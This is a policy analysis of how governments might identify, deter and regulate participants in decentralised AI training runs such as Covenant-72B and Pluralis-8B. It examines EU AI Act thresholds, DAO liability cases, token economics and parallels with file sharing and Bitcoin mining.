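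A careful peer can break the trail by trading its tokens for a cryptocurrency that hides payments, using an exchange that requires no documents, or selling privately for cash. Each method costs money or adds risk, and the costs grow with the amount sold or traded. A hobbyist who earns $100 in tokens can leave them unsold, but a peer that rents a large server must sell tokens regularly or have a lot of money from elsewhere.

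### One owner, many identities

An investigator also has to work out which IDs belong to the same owner. If several IDs share a coldkey, the link is visible on the ledger. An owner who uses a separate coldkey for each ID can still reveal the link by sending their earnings to one deposit address.

Internet addresses can also reveal a common owner. *Friend or Foe?* (2025) studied Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for private payments, and found six blocks of 254 addresses in which every address appeared as a peer. All six blocks belonged to one network operator, whose addresses accounted for 1,582 peers in total. Independent users are unlikely to fill whole blocks by chance, so one party probably ran most of these peers. The addresses alone can't show whether that party was the network operator or one of its customers.

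On Bittensor, an ID is a numbered place in a subnet, and a newcomer may take over a number that someone else has lost. Lidin and colleagues allowed for these changes of ownership in their count of peers. An investigator who looked up the current holder of a number could accuse someone who joined after the run ended. The ledger shows which hotkey held each number at each moment, so this mistake is avoidable, but it would not show that a peer had privately sold the hotkey itself.

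Counting addresses over a long period causes a different error. *The Cloud Strikes Back* (2023) put 79.6% of IPFS nodes in data centres, while a study from the year before found less than 3%. Much of the gap seems to come from home users, whose addresses change often. If a network has one cloud server and one home computer that gets a new address every day, a crawler will collect 31 addresses in 30 days, and the cloud's share will appear to be 3% when it is really half. A government that relied on such a count would prepare to deal with thousands of hobbyists when it could reach most of the network through a few hosting companies.

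### Volunteers, renters and companies

Home volunteers are the hardest participants to identify as a group, though any one careless volunteer would be easy enough to find. A state that wanted the names of everyone behind Pluralis-8B's 330 contributor nodes might need orders to dozens of internet providers in many countries, and some of those orders would lead to a VPN or a shared address. Starting with Pluralis would be quicker, because its web service admits every peer and presumably sees each peer's address. That would work only while Pluralis was within the state's reach and kept the records.

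Someone who rents an eight-processor server is easier to trace, even if the network lets them join anonymously. At $50 an hour, the rent for a 90-day run comes to $108,000. A hosting company is unlikely to rent out that much without knowing something about who is paying, and the renter probably has to sell tokens to cover the bill. Covenant-72B had only about two dozen active peers at a time, so an investigator could spend weeks on each. A determined renter could still sign the contract through a shell company, or choose a host in a country that ignores foreign requests. Finding most of a run's renters therefore seems realistic for a state with good access to Cloudflare, the main hosting companies and the exchanges, but much less so for other states.

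A company that contributes under its own name is already identified. Many partners in a permissioned run want the publicity, and even if the organiser never publishes their names, they are in its emails and contracts. An investigator would then mainly need to find out which employees approved the contribution and which country they work in, and could get most of that from the company's own files.

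## Who could be held responsible, and would punishing contributors deter them?

Even after a government identifies the peers, it has to demand something they can do, and how much each peer can do depends on how the collective is organised.

When a company leads a training run, the government can deal with the company directly. According to Kryś and colleagues, six of the best-known start-ups in the field had raised a total of about $145 million by mid-2025, including $50 million for Nous Research and $7.6 million for Pluralis. Such companies have directors, bank accounts and investors, and they can switch off their own machines. Pluralis could probably have ended Pluralis-8B in an afternoon, because it apparently supplied most of the computing power. Covenant AI was less able to stop its run, because its peers already had the weights and the code.

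The foundations behind Bittensor can halt the chain or cut off a subnet, but they can't make peers delete weights or stop exchanging updates through cloud storage. A court would have to order specific acts within the foundations' power, because American courts generally don't hold people in contempt for failing to do something they can't do.

In a leaderless run, a peer can withdraw only itself. If a government threatens to fine every peer unless the whole run stops, a peer that leaves can still be fined, so the threat gives it little reason to leave. The government has to exempt each peer that leaves, whatever the others do. Even then, the run ends only if enough peers leave.

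Tying responsibility to control also gives organisers a reason to give up control. In 2021 the founders of bZx, a trading service on Ethereum, handed it to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that decides by voting with tokens. One founder told the community that there would be nothing the founders could really do when regulators asked them to comply. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, quoted the remark when it sued.

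### Who is the "provider" in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a consortium has a model developed by several people or organisations, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. This has to be assessed case by case.

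On that reading, Covenant AI is the provider of Covenant-72B, and the peers are not providers because they supplied computing power for a model that someone else published. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, even though they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

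This scheme is hard to apply to a leaderless collective. Suppose two dozen anonymous peers finish training a model and one of them uploads it to a public repository under an invented name. The uploader may be the provider, but the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and a volunteer could argue that the project was a hobby. The collective might be the provider instead, but then the Commission would have to find someone to pay the fine.

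The provider's duties also come too late to stop most runs, because they generally apply once the model is on the market. The Act's definition leaves out models that developers are still using for research or prototyping. Developers must notify the Commission earlier only if they expect a model to pass the much higher threshold for "systemic risk".

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model recalled from the market. The maximum fine exceeds what Pluralis had raised by mid-2025, so a company has reason to take it seriously. A recall would have little effect on copies people had already downloaded.

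### Thresholds and actual runs

The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. An unusually versatile model can still qualify below that threshold, and a model above it can be excluded if it does only a narrow task. The threshold still applied after the EU amended the Act in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

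Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman summarises its main demands as transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million. This is how the runs compare:

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose mark (10²³) | Share of EU systemic-risk threshold (10²⁵) | Share of California threshold (10²⁶) |
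|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | Below | 0.26% | 0.026% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Below | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience (first run) | 2.9 × 10²³ | Above | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Above | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above | 50 times the threshold | 5 times the threshold |

No documented open run comes near the two higher thresholds, but one with enough money could. In Rahman's simulation, 34 sites with 16 Nvidia GH200 processors each, costing about $31 million in total, could do as much useful training as 10²⁵ FLOP in one data centre. Matching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

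The 34 sites would be only 37% as efficient as a single data centre, so they would have to perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to do that work. The European Commission counts all operations, however inefficient, so a collective would cross the legal threshold with a weaker model than a company training in one place. The collective could not get under the threshold by treating each peer's work as a separate run, because when a developer averages several sets of weights, the Commission adds up the compute that went into all of them.

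### Modified models and token income

The weights of Covenant-72B are public, so another group could continue training them. The European Commission would normally treat that group as a provider only if it used more than a third of the original compute. That threshold is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or training on about 370 billion tokens. Covenant AI used 14.8 billion tokens to turn the model into a chatbot, so an ordinary hobby project would fall far below the threshold.

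This rule works less well for a contest like Teutonic, where each peer starts from the current best model, the "king", and tries to improve it. If each of the 203 changes of king had added 2% to the model's compute, the total would have grown 56-fold, though no single change would have added close to a third. The Commission could presumably treat the contest as one collaboration and its organiser as the provider, but its published examples include nothing similar, so it would have to make that argument itself.

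Open-source providers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators and other companies, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training text. The exemption applies only if the model has public weights and a free licence, poses no systemic risk and isn't monetised.

A collective that pays its peers in tokens probably still qualifies for the exemption. In all the European Commission's examples of monetisation, users give something up to get the model, such as a fee, attention to advertisements or personal data. Bittensor's new tokens go to the people who train the model, and anyone can download Covenant-72B without buying a token. If users had to spend tokens to run a model, the collective would probably lose the exemption. The Commission's guidelines don't mention tokens, though, and they define monetisation broadly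 enough for the Commission to take a stricter view.

### Token-governed groups in American courts

The handover did not protect bZx's founders. They and their company settled with the CFTC in September 2022 for $250,000, over trading the agency considered illegal. On the same day, the CFTC sued the group that had taken over, by then called Ooki DAO. The agency delivered the lawsuit through the help box on the group's website and a post in its online forum. The judge later ordered it to serve the founders too, as identifiable token holders.

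Nobody defended Ooki DAO in court, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment against it. According to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, the court ruled that the CFTC had pleaded enough facts to show that the DAO was an unincorporated association under California law. The court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, stop trading and take down its website. The CFTC pursued the DAO as a group and did not ask the court to make individual voters pay.

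*Samuels v. Lido DAO* went further towards individual liability. Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens of Lido DAO, which runs a service for staking on Ethereum. He sued the DAO and several of its investors, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. According to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), an entry in a case-law database, the defence argued that Lido DAO was only software and could not be sued. On 18 November 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the main claims. He found that Samuels had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership, which is how California law treats people who run a business together without registering a company.

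A judge found it plausible that three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, had become partners in Lido by taking a meaningful part in its governance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, from the case because the complaint did not allege that it had participated. An earlier California ruling about bZx had suggested that holding governance tokens might be enough to make someone a partner.

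Both precedents are weak, because one came from a case that nobody defended and the other decided only whether the complaint could proceed. The judge in the second case left the partnership's exact limits to a later stage. As of June 2026, Midpage listed no later history for that decision, though such lists can be incomplete.

If other courts follow them, an active member could face severe liability. JD Supra's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* notes that under California law, partners are "liable jointly and severally" unless they have agreed otherwise, so a creditor can collect the whole debt from whichever partner has the money. In a training collective, the most likely partners would be the people who hold the upgrade keys and perhaps the largest scoring validators. A peer has a better defence. California presumes that someone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, but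 not if the share is payment for services, which reasonably describes tokens earned by training.

Members can also avoid personal liability by registering an organisation, but this gives the state a legal person to act against. Since July 2024 Wyoming has offered a legal form designed for DAOs with at least 100 members.

### Contributing computing power is generally legal

Partnership law determines who pays for a wrong, but only if there was one. The CFTC accused Ooki DAO of illegal trading, and Samuels accused Lido of selling unregistered securities. Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a law against simply contributing computing power to an open training run. The AI Act puts no duty on a person who lends a graphics card, and SB 53 applies to developers of models far larger than any collective has trained.

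A peer can still break other laws, for example by using an employer's machines without permission, copying copyrighted books as part of the training text, or dealing with someone under sanctions. But to punish participation itself, a government would need a new law, and its criminal penalties could apply only to what peers did after it took effect.

Rahman describes a proposal by Scher and colleagues (2025) that would apply directly to the peers. It is an international agreement to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes Covenant-72B. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Covenant AI expected each peer to have eight B200s, which equal about 18 H100s by peak speed, so peers would have had to register those machines, though the rule would not cover a single gaming card.

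### What would make a peer leave?

Suppose a country has passed a law against taking part in a certain run. In the simplest model, a peer leaves if

qL > G

where q is the chance of a penalty, L is its size in dollars, and G is the net gain from staying. The table applies this to a hobbyist with one gaming card and to someone who rents a server with eight processors at $50 an hour. Apart from the rent, the amounts are made up for illustration.

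| | Hobbyist, 40-day run | Renter, 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens earned | $100 | $130,000 |
| Value of the enjoyment | $60 | $0 |
| Electricity or rent | $90 | $108,000 |
| Net gain (G) | $70 | $22,000 |
| Penalty needed at a 1% chance | $7,000 | $2.2 million |
| Penalty needed at a 10% chance | $700 | $220,000 |
| Penalty needed at a 50% chance | $140 | $44,000 |

The hobbyist gains so little that even a modest fine could outweigh the gain, but is harder to find than the renter. If the chance of being found were 1% for the hobbyist and 50% for the renter, the fines needed to deter them would be $7,000 and $44,000. The renter's fine would be easier to defend as proportionate, because it is only twice what the renter gains, while the hobbyist's fine is a hundred times what the hobbyist gains.

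Deterrence depends on how likely peers think they are to be caught, and a few publicised cases can raise that estimate well above the real figure for a while. Criminologists also generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment, as Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). In practice, a state would therefore probably do better to find more peers than to raise the fine, even though doubling either has the same effect in the formula.

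A peer in the middle of a run also has to consider whether leaving would help. If q₁ is the chance of a penalty after staying, q₀ the chance after leaving now, and g the gain still to come, it leaves when

(q₁ − q₀)L > g

On day 60, the renter still has about $7,300 to gain by staying and faces a possible fine of $50,000. If the chance of a fine is 50% for staying and 40% for leaving, leaving reduces the expected fine by only $5,000, so the renter stays. If the government promises not to fine anyone who leaves by Friday, leaving reduces the expected fine by $25,000, so the renter leaves. This amnesty costs the government very little, provided the peers believe the promise.

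### Why the others may stay

A token network typically pays out a fixed number of tokens however many peers share them, so when one paid peer leaves, the rest can earn more. Suppose 24 renters share $3.12 million, which gives each the $130,000 in the table. The government then threatens a $50,000 fine, and each renter has a 50% chance of being caught. The expected penalty of $25,000 exceeds their individual gain of $22,000, so all 24 seem to have a reason to leave.

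Once one contributor has left, the remaining 23 receive about $135,700 each, and each one's gain rises to $27,700. That is more than the expected penalty, so they stay. To shrink the group to 12, the government would need an expected penalty of more than $132,000, or six times the original gain. At a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $264,000.

Even that might only slow the run. With 12 updates per round instead of its average of 16.9, Covenant-72B would have trained on less text in each round and taken about 40% longer.

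The calculation assumes that the token keeps its price, but the price might fall if the government prosecuted the network's participants. Volunteers may also behave differently. They don't earn more when others leave, and someone who joined to help build a good model may lose interest when the run starts to look hopeless. Others may stay as an act of defiance. All these motives are part of G in the formula, and they are hard to measure.

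### What mass lawsuits did to file sharing

The closest large precedent for punishing contributors is the American music industry's campaign against people who shared songs online. The Recording Industry Association of America sued its first 261 people in September 2003. By the time it gave up mass lawsuits in December 2008, it had taken legal action against about 35,000 people. Most settled, typically for a few thousand dollars.

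At first the campaign seemed to work. The Pew Internet & American Life Project surveyed American internet users by telephone before and after the first lawsuits. The share who said they downloaded music fell from 29% (about 35 million people) in spring 2003 to 14% (18 million) at the end of the year. By early 2004 the share was back up to 18%, though some of those people were using the new legal shops.

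The survey may understate file sharing, because people who have just heard about the lawsuits have a reason to lie to a telephone interviewer. Thomas Karagiannis and colleagues (2004), in *Is P2P dying or just hiding?*, measured traffic on major internet links instead. Earlier measurements had looked for file sharing on the connection ports it normally used, but many programs had moved to other ports. Karagiannis and colleagues looked for patterns in the data itself and found no decline, so some of the apparent deterrence was probably concealment.

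*Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee et al., 2006) tracked more than 2,000 users of a file-sharing network through the music industry's legal threats. The researchers could see how many files each person offered, which is better evidence about behaviour than a survey. Sharing fell, and heavy sharers reacted differently from light ones, but plenty of music remained available.

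A Swedish study gives the clearest estimate of how long such an effect lasts. In April 2009 a new law made it easier for copyright holders to identify file sharers through their internet providers. In *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014), Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had not passed a similar law at the time. Over the first six months, internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36%. After that the effects almost disappeared, probably because there was little enforcement.

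The expected-penalty model helps explain why the threat faded. If the American industry acted against 35,000 of some 35 million downloaders over five years, each downloader's chance of a penalty in that period was about one in a thousand. With a settlement of $4,000, the expected cost was $4. People who changed their behaviour in 2003 had probably overestimated the risk, and they had years to learn that it was small.

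A training collective is more exposed than a file-sharing network. Training slows when computing power leaves, whereas a song stays available as long as one person shares it. A state can also pursue a large fraction of two dozen peers, which the music industry could never do with millions of users, and a six-month scare would outlast a 90-day run. But the music industry was enforcing an existing copyright law, and many of its targets were ordinary households with no plan to resist, whereas someone who rents a $108,000 server can afford a lawyer.

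### Small contributors and large ones

Fining hobbyists would be hard to justify. On one day in May 2026, Pluralis-8B's 330 contributor nodes supplied 8% of the computing power, or about 0.02% each if they had shared the work equally. A fine large enough to deter people whom the state rarely catches would be far out of proportion to that contribution. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, one of the few people to go to trial after the music industry sued them for file sharing, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

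Mistakes are also more likely when a state pursues many small targets. In 2003 the recording industry dropped a case against a 66-year-old woman because her Macintosh could not run the file-sharing program she was accused of using. A government that identified contributors by shared internet addresses would make similar errors, and might scare people away from harmless volunteer projects like Folding@home. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024, warns that controlling AI development too tightly could drive much of it out of sight, as happened in the war on drugs.

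A state could exempt hobbyists with gaming cards by applying the law only to owners and renters of large servers. The law would still cover nearly all the computing power in both Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. Investigators could also focus on fewer people, which would raise the chance of a penalty and allow smaller fines.

That reply depends on large peers continuing to supply most of the computing power. One of Covenant AI's eight-processor machines has roughly the peak speed of 110 gaming cards of the Nvidia RTX 4090 class, so about 2,600 cards could in theory replace the 24 machines active at a time. Slow home connections would raise the number considerably, but volunteers supplied far more cards than that to Folding@home. If a collective ran mostly on volunteers' cards, a state would find few large peers to punish and would have to go after the organisers or accept the training run.

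## What does a token pay for, and does training stop when its price falls?

A fall in the token's price, like a fine, can make renting a server for a training run unprofitable, but it affects every paid peer without the state having to identify any of them. How well this works depends on how peers turn new tokens into payments to hosting companies.

### From new tokens to a hosting bill

Bittensor creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day. Until 14 December 2025 it created 7,200 a day. If the price of TAO falls from $337 to $284, the value of a day's new tokens goes from

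3,600 × $337 ≈ $1.21 million

to

3,600 × $284 ≈ $1.02 million

which is a drop of 16%. Some published figures are twice as high as they should be. Yellow's *Bittensor’s Decentralized AI Network Is Growing, But Who Actually Controls It?* (2026) still used the old rate in April and arrived at $1.79 million a day with TAO at only $248.

Peers don't receive this new TAO directly. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the chain divides it among the subnets and adds it to their pools. A pool is a reserve of TAO and the subnet's own token, where anyone can exchange one for the other at a price set by a formula. Some of the new TAO goes to buying subnet tokens from the pool.

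Peers, which Bittensor calls miners, earn subnet tokens. The chain creates up to one of these per block for each subnet's participants, or 7,200 a day. By default, 18% go to the subnet's owner, 41% to the peers, and 41% to the scoring validators and the people who stake with them. An owner can now change this split, but the peers' part can't go below 33%. A peer then pays its bill in four steps:

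1. It receives its part of the peers' 2,952 subnet tokens a day, according to its scores.
2. It sells them to the pool for TAO.
3. It sells the TAO on an exchange for dollars.
4. It pays the hosting company.

If p is the price of the subnet token in TAO and P is the price of TAO in dollars, the peers of one subnet together earn

2,952 × p × P

dollars a day. At Cruz's price, renting Covenant-72B's active machines would have cost about $29,300 a day. To cover that, a subnet token has to be worth about $9.90, which is 0.029 TAO when TAO is at $337 and 0.035 TAO when it is at $284. The most valuable subnets have traded well above that. Taostats' *How emission is determined* uses a price of 0.0786 TAO for Chutes, the largest, in a worked example.

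Peers can't always sell at the quoted price, though. In a pool that holds T TAO and A subnet tokens, with equal weight on each side, someone who sells x subnet tokens gets

T × x / (A + x)

Selling a tenth as many tokens as the pool holds brings in 9% less TAO than the quoted price suggests and lowers that price by 17%. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, studied daily blockchain records up to March 2026 and found that the typical pool among the smallest third of subnets held about 540 TAO, then worth $186,000. Such a pool could not have covered even one week of rent for peers with Covenant-72B's costs unless new TAO kept coming in. Maymin co-owns a project on Bittensor, but this finding is unfavorable to the network.

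The dollars come mainly from people who buy TAO and subnet tokens as an investment. In *State of Bittensor*, Gaspar (2026) put the network's own revenue at about $17 million a year, mostly from fees. At $284 each, the new TAO issued in a year is worth about $373 million, over twenty times that revenue. Gaspar works for the crypto trading firm FalconX and owns SubnetStats, a data company that benefits from interest in Bittensor, so he has no reason to understate the revenue. Several subnets also have paying customers, but training depends heavily on investors who expect the token to be worth something later.

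### How one subnet's losses can grow

Bittensor has changed the rule for dividing new TAO among subnets twice since Covenant-72B. From November 2025 to June 2026, a subnet's share depended on how much capital investors moved in or out of it, and BTC-ECHO reported that subnets losing capital received nothing. Since 23 June 2026, according to Taostats, the share has been based on the price of the subnet's token, and a subnet that withholds its peers' pay gets a smaller share. Learn Bittensor also describes a model based on an average of the token's price over time.

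On 27 July the developers added a "gate" that shrinks the shares of weak subnets. With the default settings, it multiplies a subnet's share s by

1 / (1 + (θ/s)³)

where θ is the 32nd-highest share. The chain then scales up the results so that they add to the full emission. A subnet exactly at θ keeps half its share before this scaling. If its token price then halves while the others hold steady, it keeps only a ninth of a share that is itself half as large. Its new TAO falls by about 89%.

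The peers would still receive the same number of subnet tokens, but much less TAO would flow into the pool where they sell them. The averaging delays this effect. A fall in the dollar price of TAO doesn't cause it, because it doesn't change the subnets' relative prices.

A state could not easily cause such a fall by trading. It would first have to buy the subnet's tokens, and buying them from the pool raises the price as much as selling them later lowers it. Those who already hold a lot of tokens can lower the price just by selling. When Covenant AI sold its holdings in April 2026, the prices of its three subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40% almost immediately, according to Gaspar.

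### When a peer switches off

The renter in the earlier example earns $130,000 in tokens over 90 days and pays $108,000 for a server, for a profit of $22,000. If that calculation assumes TAO at $337, and TAO then falls to $284 while the subnet token keeps its price in TAO, the renter would earn about $109,600. The profit would shrink to about $1,600, but the renter would still have a reason to continue.

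In general, a peer continues while

hP > c

where h is what it earns per hour, measured in TAO, P is the price of TAO, and c is what it would gain per hour by stopping. This renter earns about 0.179 TAO an hour. The table shows how the stopping price changes with the peer's costs. The $50 rent is Cruz's figure, the electricity figure assumes 14 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the other two amounts are made up.

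| Peer's position | Gain per hour from stopping | TAO price at which it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rents by the hour | $50 | $280 |
| Rents from a cheaper host | $40 | $224 |
| Owns the server and could rent it out for $30 | $30 | $168 |
| Owns the server and has no other use for it | $1.40 | $8 |
| Has paid for 90 days and can't resell the time | $0 | Not before the contract ends |

A renter who hopes TAO will recover would usually do better to buy TAO than to keep training at a loss. With TAO at $200, an hour's rent of $50 buys 0.25 TAO, while an hour of training earns 0.179. Peers who care about the model, or who expect trouble getting their place back, have other reasons to continue.

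As with fines, each departure leaves more tokens for those who stay. At a token price of $337, the 24 renters shared $3.12 million, enough to rent up to 28 servers. If the price halved, the tokens would cover 14 servers, and a run like Covenant-72B would take at least 20% longer. The price would have to fall by more than 93% before the tokens could support only one server. Real collectives pay some peers much more than others, so the weaker peers would leave sooner, but a falling price would still generally reduce the number of servers in a run long before it ended the run.

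### What happened after real price falls

No public study appears to have counted Bittensor's training peers before and after a price shock. The available records cover prices, pools and subnets. They need careful interpretation because most of the large falls coincided with other events.

TAO's price fell after the July 2024 theft, but the network's operators had also halted the chain, so a drop in training that week would not show how peers respond to lower earnings.

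TAO's price fell much more around the December 2025 halving. FXStreet's *AI Crypto Update* puts it at about $539 in early November and $142 on 6 February 2026, a loss of 74%, while other AI tokens were also falling. The halving did not reduce the number of subnet tokens that peers earned. Gaspar explains that it halved what the chain adds to the pools, so it would have affected peers only through prices.

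Maymin found that the number of subnets with an active market rose from 63 to 124 between February 2025 and March 2026, so projects did not desert the network. This count is a poor measure of computing power, because a new subnet may have hardly any machines. Epoch AI estimated, according to BTC-ECHO, that a frontier data centre had about 300 times the throughput of Subnet 3, where Covenant-72B trained. The estimate covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether the halving changed the subnet's throughput.

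Covenant-72B did run short of peers, so its organisers stretched the schedule after about 80,000 steps. Lidin and colleagues don't say what caused the shortage. At 30 steps every 21 minutes, an uninterrupted run that began on 12 September would have reached that point around 21 October, before the halving and before TAO reached $539. Long pauses could have pushed it into the period of falling prices, but the dates don't support the idea that a low token price drove the peers away.

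In April 2026 TAO's price fell because of events on Bittensor itself. CryptoPotato's *Bittensor (TAO) Collapses 20% Daily* reported a drop to $263, with a low of $253, on a day when many other cryptocurrencies rose. Subnet 3 stopped because Covenant AI had left, and other people restarted it within four days, while the token was still cheap. The departure evidently interrupted training more than the price drop did.

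A week later, 67 of the 128 subnets were withholding at least 99% of their peers' pay, and only 20 were paying all of it, according to blockchain data that Gaspar cites. The rule then in force gave subnets a reason to withhold pay, since peers who earn nothing have no tokens to sell. Gaspar suggests that some peers may have been working for free. Many were probably idle. Either way, a lower token price could hardly reduce those peers' earnings.

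TAO was at about $187 by late July, according to Coin-Turk's *TAO, kritik desteğin altına inince satış baskısı arttı*. Training on Subnet 3 continued throughout that month through the Teutonic contest, with a much smaller model than Covenant-72B. The 8-billion-parameter run that BrandingBuzz.Agency announced for Chutes cost $6,500, or about 35 TAO at July's price. The network creates that much TAO in 14 minutes. Renting Covenant-72B's machines for 90 days would have cost about $2.6 million.

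Training has continued after every price fall so far, but the work after April was on a smaller scale. The switch-off calculation would predict this, but so would the departure of the most experienced training team, and the records don't show which explanation is right.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin offers better data on what happens when a token-paid network suddenly loses computing power. Its miners compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects new bitcoin. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining, and over the following weeks several provinces ordered mining sites to close. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses data from mining pools to estimate where miners are located, put China's share of the world's mining power at 44% in May and zero in July.

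The network's total computing power fell by roughly half between mid-May and early July. It recovered by about December, as owners shipped machines abroad and miners elsewhere expanded. Some mining in China also resumed, or had never stopped. By January 2022 the Cambridge researchers again attributed about a fifth of the total to China.

Bitcoin's price had also halved between April and July, but that can't explain why the losses were concentrated in one country. Bitcoin's software makes the puzzle easier when computing power disappears. In early July it cut the difficulty by 28%, so each remaining machine earned nearly 40% more bitcoin for the same work. The price then rose to a record in November, which helped pay for the recovery. Recovery might be slower if a government closed sites while the token's price stayed low.

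Bitcoin mining machines are useful for almost nothing but mining, so their owners had to move them, sell them or write them off. A training peer's graphics processors have many other uses. If a country expelled them from a run, renters could hire replacements abroad within days, provided the tokens still covered the rent. If the tokens no longer covered it, owners could switch their processors to more profitable work within hours and might never switch them back. Training collectives should therefore be less vulnerable than Bitcoin to a ban in one country, but more vulnerable to a long fall in token price.

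Even Bitcoin's recovery took about six months, twice as long as Covenant-72B's training. A government that removed half of a run's peers for that long could delay the model considerably but might not stop the run, just as Bitcoin kept adding blocks throughout the summer.

### Runs that don't depend on a token

A government might find legal ways to lower a token's price, but INTELLECT-1 had no token and ran on its partners' machines. Other developers have money from investors. The $50 million that Nous Research had raised by mid-2025 would cover the compute rental for 19 runs like Covenant-72B, and Pluralis's $7.6 million would cover almost three. Nous once ran a subnet on Bittensor. It left and raised money elsewhere at a $1 billion valuation for its token, according to Gaspar, so its investors presumably care about crypto prices. A crash could make it harder for Nous to raise its next round,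 but Nous would still have the money it has already raised and not spent.

Token funding can become ordinary funding in the same way. The tokens that Covenant AI's founder sold in April were worth about $10 million, enough to rent the machines for nearly four more runs of that size. A later fall in TAO's price doesn't affect whatever he converted to dollars. A state that wants to cut off a run's funding by lowering the token's price has to act before the organisers and peers have sold.

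Companies with outside money are still limited by their budgets. Macrocosmos ended Orion-100B early because of its cost, without any attack on a token. A government could try to shrink such a budget by pressuring investors or banks, which would mean dealing with a few named firms instead of a market.

Volunteers are the least exposed to a fall in the token's price. The hobbyist in the earlier example spent $90 on electricity and valued the enjoyment at $60, so would probably stop without any tokens. Someone who thought the project was worth $100 would carry on whatever the price of TAO.

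## Which securities and sanctions powers could reach a training token?

A government can use securities law to stop promoters from selling a training token to the public, and sanctions to forbid people from dealing with whoever is behind it. Legislators did not write either with AI training in mind, and each leaves large parts of a collective uncovered.

### The Howey test

In the United States, anyone who sells a security must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. One kind of security is an "investment contract", which the statute doesn't define. Courts use a test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), about a company that sold strips of Florida citrus grove to people who had no intention of farming. The company tended the trees and shared the profits. As the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types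 of Crypto Assets* (2026) restates the test, a buyer must:

- invest money
- in a common enterprise
- with a reasonable expectation of profits from other people's efforts.

Those efforts have to be managerial and essential to the project's success, so routine technical work doesn't count. The table shows how the test applies to three kinds of training token.

| Element | Token sold to fund a run | Token earned only by training | Subnet token bought from its pool |
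|---|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Yes | Doubtful, because the peer supplies computing power | Probably, because buyers pay in TAO |
| Common enterprise | Likely, if the organisers pool the money | Arguable | Likely, because all holders depend on the same project |
| Profit from others' managerial efforts | Yes, if the organisers promise to build something | Weak for the peer, stronger for someone who buys the token from the peer | Strong if buyers rely on a named team |

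In the first case, a start-up that finances a training run by selling investors a planned token, without registration or an exemption, fairly clearly risks an SEC suit that blocks the token. Telegram, the messaging company, raised $1.7 billion from investors for a planned token. The SEC sued in October 2019 and immediately obtained a temporary order against the launch. A judge extended the ban in March 2020, and Telegram agreed to return $1.2 billion and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

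### Is TAO a security?

Bittensor's supporters put TAO in the second category. The project says it held no advance sale and that every TAO began as a reward for work. That is a good argument when applied to peers, and the SEC reasons similarly about Bitcoin-style mining, treating rewards as payment for the miner's services. But the SEC's interpretation covers only mining and staking that help validate a blockchain's transactions. Bittensor's peers don't do that, so the interpretation doesn't cover them, though its reasoning could still apply.

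The argument is weaker for people who buy TAO from another holder, because they do invest money. In *SEC v. Ripple Labs* (July 2023), a federal judge in New York ruled that Ripple's direct sales of its XRP token to institutions were investment contracts, but that its anonymous sales on exchanges were not, since buyers there couldn't know whether their money went to Ripple. Later that month, another judge of the same court, in a case against Terraform Labs, rejected any distinction based on how buyers acquired their tokens.

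The SEC and CFTC focus on what the issuer, or someone acting for it, promised before the sale. A token can stay tied to those promises after it is resold, as long as buyers reasonably expect the issuer to keep them. If the issuer promised to decentralise the network, the SEC uses the issuer's own definition of decentralisation to judge whether it has done so. Steeves's published plans to decentralise Bittensor would matter if the SEC showed that he, or a foundation behind the network, had sold TAO to buyers who relied on those plans. Without such a sale, it's hard to identify the issuer.

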